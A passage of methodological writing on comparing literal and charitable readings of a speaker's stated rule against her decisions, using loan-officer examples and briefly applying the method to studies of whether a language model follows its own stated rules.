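If the literal and charitable scores lead to different conclusions, the researcher should start with the cases on which the readings differ, which are often few enough to print in full. New readers who have not seen the decisions can say what the rule requires in those cases. The researcher can also ask the speaker the same question, preferably before she learns her scores.

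If only the literal score supports the claim that an officer follows her rule, this may be because the literal reading predicts very little, as it did for the officer with 20 applications. That officer kept to what she wrote, but six easy refusals do not show that she can describe how she decides.

Another possible reason is that the charitable reader allowed exceptions the officer never intended. The officer in the earlier example who turned down all five applicants may mean her rule literally, even when the bank lost the transfers. In that case the literal score is the better guide. But the researcher cannot use the same decisions both to reach this conclusion and to test it. If the researcher had planned to use the charitable score, the literal reading is a hypothesis to test on new applications.

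Suppose instead that a study claims a model breaks its own rules, but only the literal score supports the claim. If most of the violations are cases an ordinary listener would have excluded, like the hospital patient, the study has shown that the model left exceptions out of its answer. That would be a serious fault in a published policy that people rely on word for word, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know how it behaves, especially if nobody asked it for exceptions.

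If only the charitable score supports a claim, the researcher needs proof that the charitable reading was written before the coder saw the behaviour. A locked table of readings provides that proof, so the researcher can say that the speaker's words predict her behaviour when a sensible listener interprets them. If there is no locked table, the coder's knowledge of the behaviour may have shaped the score, and blind recoding is the obvious next step.

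Comparisons between speakers need the same treatment. Whether the loan officer appears to know her own practice better than her colleague, whose rule is more precise, depends on how a coder reads the officer's rule. If neither the officer nor a panel of new readers can say which reading is right, the researcher should report that the data do not show which speaker knows her own practice better.
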